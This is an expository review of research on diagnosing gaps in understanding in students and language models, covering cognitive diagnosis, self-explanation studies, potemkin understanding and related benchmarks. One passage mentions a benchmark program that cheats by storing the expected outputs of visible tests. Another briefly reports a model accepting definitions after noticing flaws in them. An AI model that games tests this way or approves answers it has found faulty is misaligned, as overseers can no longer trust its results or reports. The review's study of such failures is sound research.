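These scores are rough because the solutions contained few conceptual errors. Only 11% of solutions had one, so the 405 test problems probably included fewer than 50 such errors, spread over many concepts. Careless mistakes, which affected 13% of solutions, also led the models to infer gaps that weren't there. Showing the models only earlier problems on the same concepts raised Llama-4's score for missing concepts from 5% to 10% and DeepSeek-R1's from 15% to 17%. All the models date from around early 2025,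 and newer ones may do better.

In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) use one language model to write a short summary of what a student knows, based on the student's answers. A second model predicts the student's other answers from the summary alone. If the summary omits a misconception, the predictions get worse, so the researchers can train the first model to write summaries that lead to accurate predictions. This method requires a diagnosis to help predict new errors, but the second model predicts only whether an answer will be right, not which wrong answer the student will give.

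The researchers tried this on simulated students with known misconceptions. One student could add, subtract and multiply but not divide. This student also failed on sums involving a 6, forgot to carry in addition and made errors with negative numbers. A cognitive diagnosis model scored the student at 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. These scores reflect the misconceptions but don't show what they are.

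The written summary was more informative. It mentioned trouble with negative results and with multiplying by 6. But it also listed multiplying by 7, which wasn't one of the student's misconceptions, and described the student as excelling at addition despite the carrying error.

Writing the summary seems to be the hard part. When GPT-4o received a true description of each simulated student, it predicted 98% of their answers correctly. Among the models that wrote summaries, Gemma 3 found more of the misconceptions than GPT-4o did, but it also reported more that didn't exist.

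### A language model as the student

In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used cognitive diagnosis to check the results of *unlearning*, further training intended to remove knowledge or abilities from a language model. They tried eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of cyberattacks from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their "students" were the original models, the versions after unlearning and copies saved during unlearning. A Q-matrix linked thousands of questions to 13 areas of cyberattack knowledge.

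The diagnosis showed that Llama was still proficient in "collection", the gathering of data from a target, even after one method had seemingly succeeded by reducing its accuracy from 62% to 17%. Two other methods left Llama with similar accuracy, 56% and 57%, but one had mainly removed its knowledge of a single area and the other had weakened its knowledge of several.

The diagnosis added little to the overall score, since average mastery correlated at 0.93 with plain accuracy. Its advantage was the breakdown by area, but when each question tests only one area, a researcher could get a similar breakdown by calculating accuracy for each area.

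The low scores also make the wrong answers hard to interpret. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right, so a score of 17% can't be due to missing knowledge alone. Another method lowered Llama's accuracy to 14%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 62% to 29%, and it could no longer write fluently. Concluding that the model lacked knowledge of cyberattacks would be misleading if it had lost much of its ability to answer questions of any kind.

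Some assumptions of these methods fit language models better than they fit students. A model's weights don't change between questions, so the learning rate is zero and the order of the answers makes no difference. In the earlier example, one wrong answer and two right ones give 0.72 in any order. Order can matter when a model answers several questions in one conversation, because it may copy or correct its earlier answers. Researchers can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each question.

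Repeated answers to the same question are more of a problem. If a model answers a question correctly ten times, the equations give odds of more than three million to one that it has the skill, but the nine repeats add almost nothing if the model has memorised the answer. Repeating a question measures how reliably the model answers it, so a researcher needs different questions to find out whether the model has the skill.

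Lang and colleagues' "students" were not independent of each other either. All were versions of two models, and the researchers created more students by sampling from the same records of answers. A diagnosis model that learns from such a group which questions are hard may not work well on an unrelated model.

How hard a question is for a model also depends on how the researcher asks it. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions with 32 versions of the prompt, which differed in wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. When the researchers used one version to measure which questions were hard for a model, the reliability of the measurement was at most 0.65, where 1 would mean that the choice of version made no difference. Averaging all 32 versions raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.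 A wrong answer to one version of a question is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the model's understanding.

### Tests designed for models

Researchers can design behavioural tests to reduce these problems. A *minimal pair* consists of two inputs that differ only in the feature being tested, like the sentences in Manna and colleagues' grammar study. Asking whether 0.62 is larger than 0.4, and then whether 0.32 is larger than 0.4, would test for the whole-number misconception about decimals. *Controlled variants* change something that shouldn't matter, such as the names in a word problem, to see whether the model's answer changes.

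CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, turned these ideas into a general procedure based on software testing. The tester lists the abilities a language program needs, such as understanding negation, and uses templates to write many short examples for each. Some examples test an ability in its simplest form. Others change an input and check the effect on the output. If the program judges whether reviews are positive, replacing one city's name with another shouldn't change its judgement, and adding a complaint shouldn't make it more favourable.

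*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines variants with repeated trials. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

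The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Random slips alone would cause some of this drop, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each try would get four in a row right 89% of the time. To distinguish slips from gaps in understanding, a researcher would have to check whether the errors are scattered or keep occurring in the same families.

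For weaker models, the difference is large. One model could solve about 99% of the families when it had several attempts, but only 19% consistently. Such a model has some grasp of most of the tasks, but that grasp is unstable, which can't be seen from a single right answer.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so these error rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

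### Profiling weaknesses automatically

In the tests above, people decide which abilities to check. EvalTree, a 2025 method by Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues, automates that choice. A language model labels the ability that each question in an existing test requires, and the method groups similar abilities into a tree. It then reports the branches where the model under test does badly.

Lang and colleagues also used a profile to guide more training. They chose an area where unlearning had failed, such as "privilege escalation" for Llama, and had a language model generate new training material on it. Further unlearning then reduced the original model's proficiency in that area, but also slightly weakened its other abilities. This is some evidence that the profile had identified a real ability.

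A search through many areas will also find some apparent weaknesses by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 100 areas, and the test has ten questions per area. The model will score 50% or less in about three areas by chance alone. A researcher should therefore retest each apparent weakness on new questions before trying to explain it.

### Untested cases, leaked questions and hidden causes

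Behavioural tests can find only the errors that their questions bring out. Automatic profiling has the same limitation when it starts from an existing set of questions.

Another problem is *contamination*, where a test question was in a model's training data and the model may give the right answer from memory. To avoid this, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them. Testing variants of a question also helps, since a model that has memorised the answer to 3(x + 4) = 18 may still fail on 5(x + 2) = 30. A model can also get unseen questions right without the ability they are supposed to test. *HumanSightBench* (2026) notes that some questions about pictures give away part of the answer in their wording, or let a model guess the answer from general knowledge.

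Wrong answers can be just as hard to interpret. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive visual puzzles and classified the cause of each failure. Some puzzles tested reasoning by asking the model to rotate, fold or cut an object mentally, but in 35 of the 63 failures on these puzzles, the model had misread the image. Across all puzzles, the most common error was misjudging depth. A profile based only on scores would list mental rotation as a weakness, and further training in rotation would do little to help a model that had misjudged where the object was.

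## What people's explanations reveal about their understanding

When a student fails a rotation puzzle, a teacher can ask for an explanation to find out why. Psychologists have long studied how accurately such explanations reflect what people understand. People sometimes explain less than they know and sometimes claim to know more than they do, and explaining can change what they know.

### Learning by explaining

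In *Self explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) recorded college students talking aloud while they studied solved problems in mechanics. In one problem, a block hangs from three strings that meet in a knot. The textbook's solution treats the knot as the body on which the forces act, but gives no reason. A student can supply the reason by remarking that the knot is at rest, so the forces on it must add up to zero. The researchers called such remarks self-explanations.

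The study compared only eight students. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) report in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* that the four who did better on the end-of-chapter problems averaged 82% and had made about 15 self-explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had made about three.

Chi and Bassok (1988), in *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations*, an earlier report on the same research, add that all the students had passed a test on the textbook's content before they solved any of these problems. The weaker students were also poor judges of their own understanding. For each example, they said about six times that they understood and about once that they didn't. The stronger students said nine times per example that they didn't understand, so a student's claim to understand was poor evidence of understanding.

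A correlation among eight students can't show that explaining helped them. Chi and Bassok thought that good explanations reflected how strong students already studied, and they doubted that weak students would produce good explanations if encouraged to explain.

The 1994 study tested this by prompting fourteen eighth-graders to explain each of 101 sentences about the circulatory system as they read. Ten others read the same text twice without prompts. Between tests taken before and after reading, scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the other. On the harder questions, which required inferences beyond the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

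The comparison was not entirely fair. The prompted students studied for about two hours and the others for about one. At 22 places in the text, the experimenter also asked the prompted students what various parts of the system were for, which may have taught them what to look for.

Chi and colleagues also used explanations to measure understanding. Before and after the reading, each student explained 23 terms, such as "artery", and drew the path of the blood. From this they reconstructed the student's idea of the whole system. Half the students began with a single-loop model, in which blood goes from the heart to the body and back, with no separate trip to the lungs. Afterwards, 8 of the 14 prompted students had the most accurate model, with two loops, compared with 2 of the 9 unprompted students who hadn't started with it.

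Chi later described two ways self-explaining helps. One is that students fill gaps in the text. The textbook gave the purpose of only 11 of the 22 parts. For example, it said that a wall called the septum divides the heart in two, but not why, and one student worked out that the wall stops the blood on the two sides from mixing. The prompted students still got 73% right when asked about parts whose purpose the text had left out.

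Students also repair their own ideas as they explain. One boy believed that blood went from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart first, he corrected himself by explaining that it had to be "pumped through another time".

About a quarter of the self-explanations in both studies were wrong. The students who explained the most still learned the most, perhaps because once they had put a wrong idea into words, a later sentence could contradict it. A wrong explanation from someone who is still learning may therefore describe an idea they will soon drop as they read on.

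### How far the benefit extends

In 2018, Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons between students who were prompted to explain and students who weren't. The average benefit was 0.55 standard deviations, which puts the average prompted student ahead of about 70% of unprompted students. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists a benefit of 0.87 for prompts about the meaning of concepts, but 0.42 for prompts to justify something. Prompts that asked students to reflect on their own thinking had a benefit of 0.19, which was not statistically significant and came from only three studies.

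Explaining also takes time. In some mathematics experiments, its advantage disappeared when the comparison group spent that time on extra practice, although across mathematics studies the benefit is about the same whether or not researchers equalise the time. There is much less evidence that the benefit lasts or appears in ordinary classrooms. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found that worked examples helped less when they came with prompts to explain them.

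Explaining a wrong belief can entrench it. In a 2009 experiment, Kuhn and Katz had children predict outcomes and explain why they thought each factor would or wouldn't matter. The explanations were often wrong, and these children later did worse at drawing conclusions from evidence than children who had made the same predictions without explaining them. Kuhn and Katz's prompts directed the children's attention to their own theories, whereas the circulatory-system students had a correct text that kept contradicting their mistakes.

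Asking people to explain something can change their understanding as well as measure it. If a teacher asks a student to explain a rule and then gives a test, the test measures the student's understanding after an extra lesson or after practising a mistake. Chi and colleagues guarded against a similar problem when they reconstructed students' ideas by ignoring answers to direct questions, because those questions often challenged what the students had believed.

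This problem is easier to avoid with language models, because a researcher can collect an explanation in one conversation and test the model in a new one. Also testing the model in the original conversation would show whether the explanation changes its answers. A researcher can't make that comparison with a student who remembers the first attempt.

### Knowing more than one can explain

Children can follow a rule consistently without being able to state it. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Siegler showed children a balance beam with weights on pegs at different distances from the centre and asked which side would go down. He proposed four rules that children might use. The simplest is that the side with more weight goes down. The correct rule is to multiply each weight by its distance and compare the totals.

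Suppose a balance scale has four weights on the second peg to the left and two on the third peg to the right. The left side goes down, because 4 × 2 is more than 2 × 3. A child who looks only at weight gets this right, but an older child who knows that distance matters too, and not how to combine it with weight, has to guess. Siegler found that younger children did better than older ones on problems of this type. The younger children failed when the side with less weight went down because its weights were farther out, as with three weights on the first peg against two on the fourth.

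About nine in ten children made predictions that fitted one of the four rules. Siegler used predictions rather than explanations because a young child might follow a rule without being able to put it into words.

Jean Piaget, who founded much of the study of children's thinking, wanted children to give a good reason as well as the right answer. In his best-known task, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one and asks whether the amount is still the same. A good reason would be that one could pour the water back. Charles Brainerd argued in 1973 that the answer alone was the better criterion. A test that requires a reason will fail children who understand but can't express it, while repeated questions can catch those who are only guessing. A child who guesses between "the same" and "different" has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five questions in a row right.

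Even repeated questions may not reveal that a child is right for the wrong reason. In two-tier tests, students must still identify a reason, as Piaget required, but they don't have to put it into words. Which criterion is better depends partly on whether missing a gap is worse than seeing one that isn't there.

Children's gestures can show understanding that they can't put into words. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues filmed children explaining their answers to Piaget's task. A child might say that the amounts differ because one glass is taller, while using both hands to show how wide the other one is, having noticed the width without mentioning it. In several experiments, children whose gestures and words conveyed different information were more likely to benefit from teaching than those whose gestures and words matched. Two children who give the same wrong spoken explanation could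 therefore differ in how close they are to the right idea.

### Claiming more than one knows

Adults often overrate their understanding of how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was weaker or absent for facts, procedures and the plots of films, perhaps because people can more easily tell whether they can recall a capital city or a recipe.

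In this case, writing an explanation tested people's understanding. Those who had mistaken familiarity with a zip for knowledge of how it works ran out of things to write.

People's explanations of their own choices are less trustworthy. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. Shoppers favored the pairs further to the right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, from left to right), so position clearly had an effect, but nobody gave it as a reason. When asked directly whether position had influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

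Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their judgements and instead work out a plausible cause, as they would for someone else's. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation suggested the same causes as the participants.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what people report and when. While working on a task, people can accurately say what they are attending to. The shoppers had probably never attended to position, and the interviewer asked for their reasons only after they had chosen. But a solver who mutters "three x, plus four, equals eighteen" while working on 3(x + 4) = 18 reveals the mal-rule of multiplying only the first term, even if they don't know they are following it.

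Ericsson and Simon also distinguished thinking aloud from explaining. Chi and colleagues agree that thinking aloud only shows how someone solves a problem, while self-explaining adds new inferences. A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best supports the distinction. Across 94 studies, thinking aloud usually slowed people down but didn't change their performance, whereas explaining their thoughts improved it.

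Written reasoning is the closest thing a language model produces to thinking aloud, and its explanation of an answer is the closest to the shoppers' reasons. The match is loose because a person who thinks aloud puts existing thoughts into words, while a model uses the words it has written to work out the next step, and also does much of its computing without writing anything.

### What carries over to models

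A person's explanation is useful for diagnosing gaps in their understanding because it takes effort to produce, it usually comes from their own ideas, and a listener can ask about it.

People who don't understand something often have little to say about it, because explaining takes effort. The weaker physics students made a fifth as many self-explanations as the stronger ones. A language model can write a page about almost anything, so the length and fluency of its explanation reveal little about its understanding.

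Models write fluently even when researchers ask for something else. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared GPT-4.1's output with 630 remarks by ten university students who had thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The researchers gave the model what a student had just said, told it to act as a novice and asked for the next remark. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model reconstructed the whole problem and set out a solution in several steps.

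The model's remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. They scored 0.16 for similarity in meaning to what the students said next, where 1 is a perfect match. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how well two real students would match each other. When the model also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, the score rose to 0.19, but the remarks became even wordier and more orderly.

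The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 how likely the student was to get the next step right. Students got about 36% of steps right, but the model's average estimate was 69%, or 83% when it had the extra information. When it had to answer yes or no instead, it predicted success on 42% of steps without the extra information and 56% with it, so some of the overconfidence came from the form of the question. In both forms, it was not much better than chance at distinguishing the steps students got right from those they got wrong.

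GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the instructions were deliberately short, so a newer model with a fuller description of a novice might do better. The study also tested how well a model imitates someone else's confusion, not what it writes about a subject it doesn't understand itself. Still, novices' pauses and half-finished sentences help a teacher find where they are lost, and the model's text contained few such clues even when the model was imitating a novice.

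The second feature, that people usually explain things with their own ideas, also has exceptions. Chi and colleagues describe a pupil who had read about blood clots and was asked how a cut heals. He correctly explained that platelets form a scab. When asked for his own theory, he said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. He had learned the textbook's explanation without giving up the one he already had. Chi and colleagues warn that an explanation based on a text's theory doesn't show that a student has rejected other theories.

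A language model is in this pupil's position for most school subjects, because its training data contain many good explanations of them. It may reproduce one that has little to do with how it answers questions. Experiments test for this by asking models to define a concept and then use it. A correct explanation of a well-known concept should therefore be weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a pupil, while a wrong one may be stronger evidence of a gap, since the model has had so many correct versions to learn from.

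Asking a model for its "own theory" is unlikely to help as it did with the pupil, who had formed an everyday idea before he read the text. A model learned both its textbook and its everyday explanations from writing, and asking for its own view may only make its style more personal.

Follow-up questions are easier to ask of a model than of a student. A researcher can return repeatedly to the same point in a conversation and try a different question each time, while a student would be influenced by the earlier ones. But if the researcher asks why the model gave an answer, the reply may be a guess made after the fact, as the shoppers' reasons were. We would need separate evidence to know whether models can report anything about their own workings. The researcher can avoid this difficulty by asking questions that make the model use its explanation. For example, if the model has just explained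 how to multiply out a bracket, the researcher can ask it to expand 5(x + 2) and check whether the result follows from the explanation.

### Asking a model to find its own gaps

People discover gaps in their knowledge of how zips work when they try to explain it. A popular study method named after the physicist Richard Feynman uses this effect. The learner explains a topic in plain words to an imaginary beginner, looks for places where the explanation fails, and goes back to the source to fix them. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) turned the method into a prompt for language models.

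Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, saw 350 difficult questions, each with two answers written by another model, and had to pick the correct answer. With a plain prompt, it was right 64.6% of the time. When prompted to teach the topic, find the gaps in its explanation and simplify, it was right 74.0% of the time. Taking a majority vote over ten such attempts raised accuracy to 77.7%, and having the model compare the ten attempts and write a final verdict raised it to 78.6%.

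The improvement resembles the self-explanation effect, but the plain prompt was a weak comparison because it limited the model to a one-letter reply. With the teaching prompt, the model wrote about 480 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), so it could reason before answering. Any instruction to reason in writing might have helped. In a pilot, the teaching prompt scored 3 to 7 percentage points higher than three alternatives, including "let's think step by step", but the pilot had only 50 questions, so the difference was about two to four answers. Morandi also estimates that about 3 points of the improvement came from a fixed answer format, which made the model's choices easier for a program to read.

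It is also unclear whether looking for gaps was the part that helped, because Morandi didn't test the teaching prompt without that step. When he added an instruction to assess the answer before giving it, accuracy was 70.4%, lower than with the teaching prompt alone. Morandi's explanation is that a model has trouble recovering from a wrong answer it committed to earlier in the same response.

The study measured only the model's final choices. Checking whether the gaps it named were real would have been more useful for diagnosis. Some of the remaining errors suggest that the method misses a particular kind of gap. Of the 75 questions the full method got wrong, about a quarter involved two computer programs, one of which cheated by storing the expected outputs of the visible tests. The model read the code without running it and made the same mistake in all ten attempts.

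## Correct explanations followed by failed application

In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained this correctly. But when it had to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended with "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When researchers asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

The example comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, in which Marina Mancoridis and colleagues ask when a good explanation or exam score shows that a model understands a concept. The title refers to the fake villages that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin built to impress Catherine the Great.

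### Why an exam for people may not work for models

An exam covers only a tiny part of what someone could do with a concept, but Mancoridis and colleagues explain formally why it can still be enough to test a person's understanding. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function f that gives each relevant text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. For the haiku, a three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables, the relevant texts include poems and possible definitions. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that people might hold, right or wrong.

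A *keystone set*, S, is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation can get entirely right. In symbols, if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Suppose people made only two mistakes about haikus: some thought the middle line had 8 syllables, and others accepted any three-line poem. An examiner could catch both mistakes by asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, because anyone who made either one would say yes. But a model might accept any three lines with 17 syllables in total. It would pass the exam by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18, but would wrongly accept a 6-6-5 poem. In the paper's terms, the 6-6-5 poem is a *potemkin*, a question that a model gets wrong even though it answered the whole keystone set correctly.

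An exam that works for people is valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways. Mancoridis and colleagues write this condition as F_l = F_h, where F_l and F_h are the sets of interpretations that models and people might hold. A weaker condition is enough, because the exam still works if people make some mistakes that models never make. The exam fails when models make mistakes that people don't and the questions don't catch them. A model's score would then still predict its score on similar questions, but not how well it uses the concept elsewhere.

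Some indirect evidence suggests that models and people think of concepts differently. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned inner states less often than people do, and their answers correlated poorly with people's but well with each other's. Larger models were no closer to people. However, a model might associate a concept with different things than people do and still apply it correctly. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk found a moderate overlap between models' and students' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Neither result shows whether a model that can define a concept can also use it.

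### Defining and using 32 concepts

To test this directly, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

In the *classification* task, a model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists chose the correct labels by majority vote. In the *generation* task, the model wrote an instance under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In the *editing* task, it changed an example to make it fit the concept or stop fitting it, for instance by supplying the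 missing part of a haiku.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing would get half the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 equivalent to guessing. They didn't rescale the other two rates.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
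| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The doubled figure, 55%, can be read as the share of classification questions the models guessed on, rather than the share they got wrong. A model that knew the answer to 45% of the questions and guessed the rest would get half of its guesses wrong, which gives an error rate of 27.5%. The models also varied a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

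These numbers give a rough estimate of the sensitivity of definitions, meaning the proportion of gaps that show up as a faulty definition. About 211 of the 224 definitions were right and 13 were wrong. Each model had one generation task per concept, so about 84 of the correct definitions were paired with a failed attempt to use the concept. If every failure indicates a gap and all 13 wrong definitions were also paired with failures, the definitions revealed 13 of 97 gaps, a sensitivity of about 13%. The sensitivity would be lower if some models defined a concept wrongly but used it correctly.

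A correct definition is also weak evidence that the model will succeed. Models succeeded 60% of the time when they gave a correct definition, compared with at least 57% of the time across all 224 tasks.

Not every failure indicates a gap, since a model might write a good analogy but forget to include a required word such as "gravity". A single correct definition may also be too weak a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by requiring models to classify several examples correctly, as well as give the definition, to pass. Models that met this stricter standard did only slightly better on further examples than models that had passed on the definition alone.

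### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent wrong idea of it, or its idea may change from one task to the next. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept. In a separate query, they showed the model its own text and asked whether it was an example. A model with the consistent wrong idea that haikus have 5-8-5 syllables would write such a poem and then accept it. If a model rejects its own example, its idea of the concept is unstable.

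The models gave inconsistent answers 11% of the time on average, which the paper doubles to get an incoherence score of 0.22. Much of the inconsistency came from GPT-4o, at 32%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 30%. The other seven models in this test ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%.

The paper concludes that the failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding. This fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which gave inconsistent answers only 2% of the time but failed 39% of the generation tasks. DeepSeek-R1 may have had stable misconceptions, or judging its own examples may have been easier than completing the researchers' tasks.

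The paper's second way of finding potemkins needs no human graders:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each question correctly, as far as it can. It also writes slightly wrong answers, so that a model can't do well by approving everything.
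4. In a new query, the same model grades each answer. Any grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin.

In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about how two people are related if the first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but didn't accept that answer when grading it.

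When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. The researchers argue that the model has misunderstood the concept in either case. The procedure misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so they call the result a lower bound. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which means 31% of the grades were not as expected.

A model can give a wrong grade because it is biased toward accepting or rejecting answers, but the argument assumes that it does so only when it misunderstands the concept. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models thousands of definitions from an international standard, along with altered versions. In the definition of a hyperparameter, they shortened "the structure of a neural network" to "the structure". Most of the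 models, including GPT-5.2, spotted the altered definitions well but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 instead often accepted definitions after noticing a problem with them.

A grader that finds fault too readily would produce potemkins even if it understood the concept. The results for OpenAI's o3-mini suggest that something like this may have happened. It disagreed with itself over 1.5% of its own examples, but gave unexpected grades to 33% of its own answers. The slightly wrong answers may instead have been hard to detect, or the MMLU concepts may have been harder. In any case, 31% isn't a reliable lower bound on misunderstanding, and the tasks that people or purpose-built programs graded are better evidence.

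### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no person would give the models' combination of right and wrong answers, but they didn't give the tasks to people. They reviewed the failures and judged that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make those mistakes. This is convincing for "out" and "soft". But one of the game theory tasks required a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. An economics student who can define the term might well get that wrong. Some errors on the Reddit posts may also be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

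People can also state an idea without using it. The pupil who recited the textbook's account of how a cut heals had a different theory of his own, and students can memorise definitions for an exam. If people who can define a concept sometimes can't use it, then a definition isn't a keystone in the paper's sense, and a model that defines a concept and then fails to apply it hasn't produced a potemkin.

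Both objections weaken the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, but they matter less for finding gaps in a model's understanding. If these models couldn't reliably use the concepts they had defined, then a correct definition was poor evidence that they understood the concept, even if people would have failed just as often.

### Two other studies from 2025

*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) also checked models against their own explanations. GPT-4o, o1-preview and other models explained topics from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model turned its explanations into multiple-choice questions, wrote three paraphrases of each question, and later answered them all without seeing the explanations. The models were less accurate on these questions than on MMLU-Pro, especially in subjects such as biology and psychology, where they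 had done well on the original test.

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro interpret this as a gap between explaining and understanding. But one set of questions could have been harder than the other, and each model wrote its own answer key, so a correct answer would count as an error if the key was wrong. The models usually gave the same answer to all four versions of a question, with average consistency scores between 0.85 and 0.97, where 1 means no variation. This suggests that few of the errors were one-off mistakes, but if the key was wrong, a model that consistently answered correctly would also be marked wrong every time.

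The researchers also suggest using the method to rank models without an outside test. Its results correlated with MMLU-Pro scores at 0.36, which is too weak for a reliable ranking because one set of scores accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) focuses on why models fail to follow procedures they can explain. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger. Yet it could explain how to compare decimals, and when it worked through the same numbers as a teaching example, it correctly concluded that 9.90 is larger than 9.11.

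Pupils who treat the digits after the decimal point as a whole number would also choose 9.11, because 11 is larger than 9. But a pupil with that misconception would probably get the teaching example wrong too. So the same wrong answer can have different causes in a pupil and a model, and here the explanation helps to tell them apart. The explanation is evidence that the model didn't consistently follow the whole-number rule, though it doesn't show that the model could reliably follow the right one.

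Zhang argues that such models can explain a procedure but can't execute it, for three reasons. A model's representation of "9.11" mixes its uses as a decimal, a date and a software version. The layers that compute the result can only approximate exact operations. And learning to predict text doesn't give a model a mechanism for controlling its calculations with its description of the procedure. He expects the problem to persist in larger models unless their design changes.

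The analysis covers models without tools or extended written reasoning, and many current models use both. The claim that models can't learn exact procedures may also be too strong. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes research on a small Llama model that adds numbers with a group of 28 *neurons*, the units in its network. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month is eight months after June, by converting June to 6 and adding 8. This is much closer to a general procedure than to a collection of memorised sums.

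### The gap in newer models

The seven models in the potemkin benchmark are old by the standards of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published benchmark results for newer models, so it is unclear how often those models would fail to use a concept they had defined. Several 2026 studies measure related gaps, mostly on longer tasks.

In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, on an economic model in which two firms compete for customers who care about both price and distance. Three of the questions required inferring something hidden, such as a rival's costs, from the results of the competition. GPT-5.2 graded whether each response identified the right principle and whether it applied the principle correctly. GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 of 27 responses and applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini identified it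 in 10 and applied it correctly in 5.

Singh's figures also seem to show that eight of GPT-5-mini's responses stated the right principle but failed to apply it. If so, two of the ten responses that stated the principle succeeded, compared with three of the other 17. Stating the principle would then be almost useless for predicting success, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

Singh also had the models state their principles first, then make predictions, then decide. GPT-5-mini now identified the right principle in seven responses and applied it in seven, and Singh describes the gap as closed. But four of the seven responses that identified the principle still failed to apply it. The totals matched partly because fewer responses identified the principle than before.

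A high overall score can also hide faulty steps. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tested whether models could reconstruct and apply the procedures of famous investors. Warren Buffett's first step, for instance, is to reject companies in fields he doesn't understand, and he has said that pharmaceuticals is one of them. A model that discusses a drug company's share price has therefore already failed to apply his procedure, even if the discussion is good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 out of 1 on an overall measure of how well it reconstructed the procedures. On a stricter measure that checked each step, the leading models scored about 0.77 for reconstructing a procedure and only about 0.6 for applying one to a new case. These results are preliminary because Chen and Qu did not use the same judge throughout.

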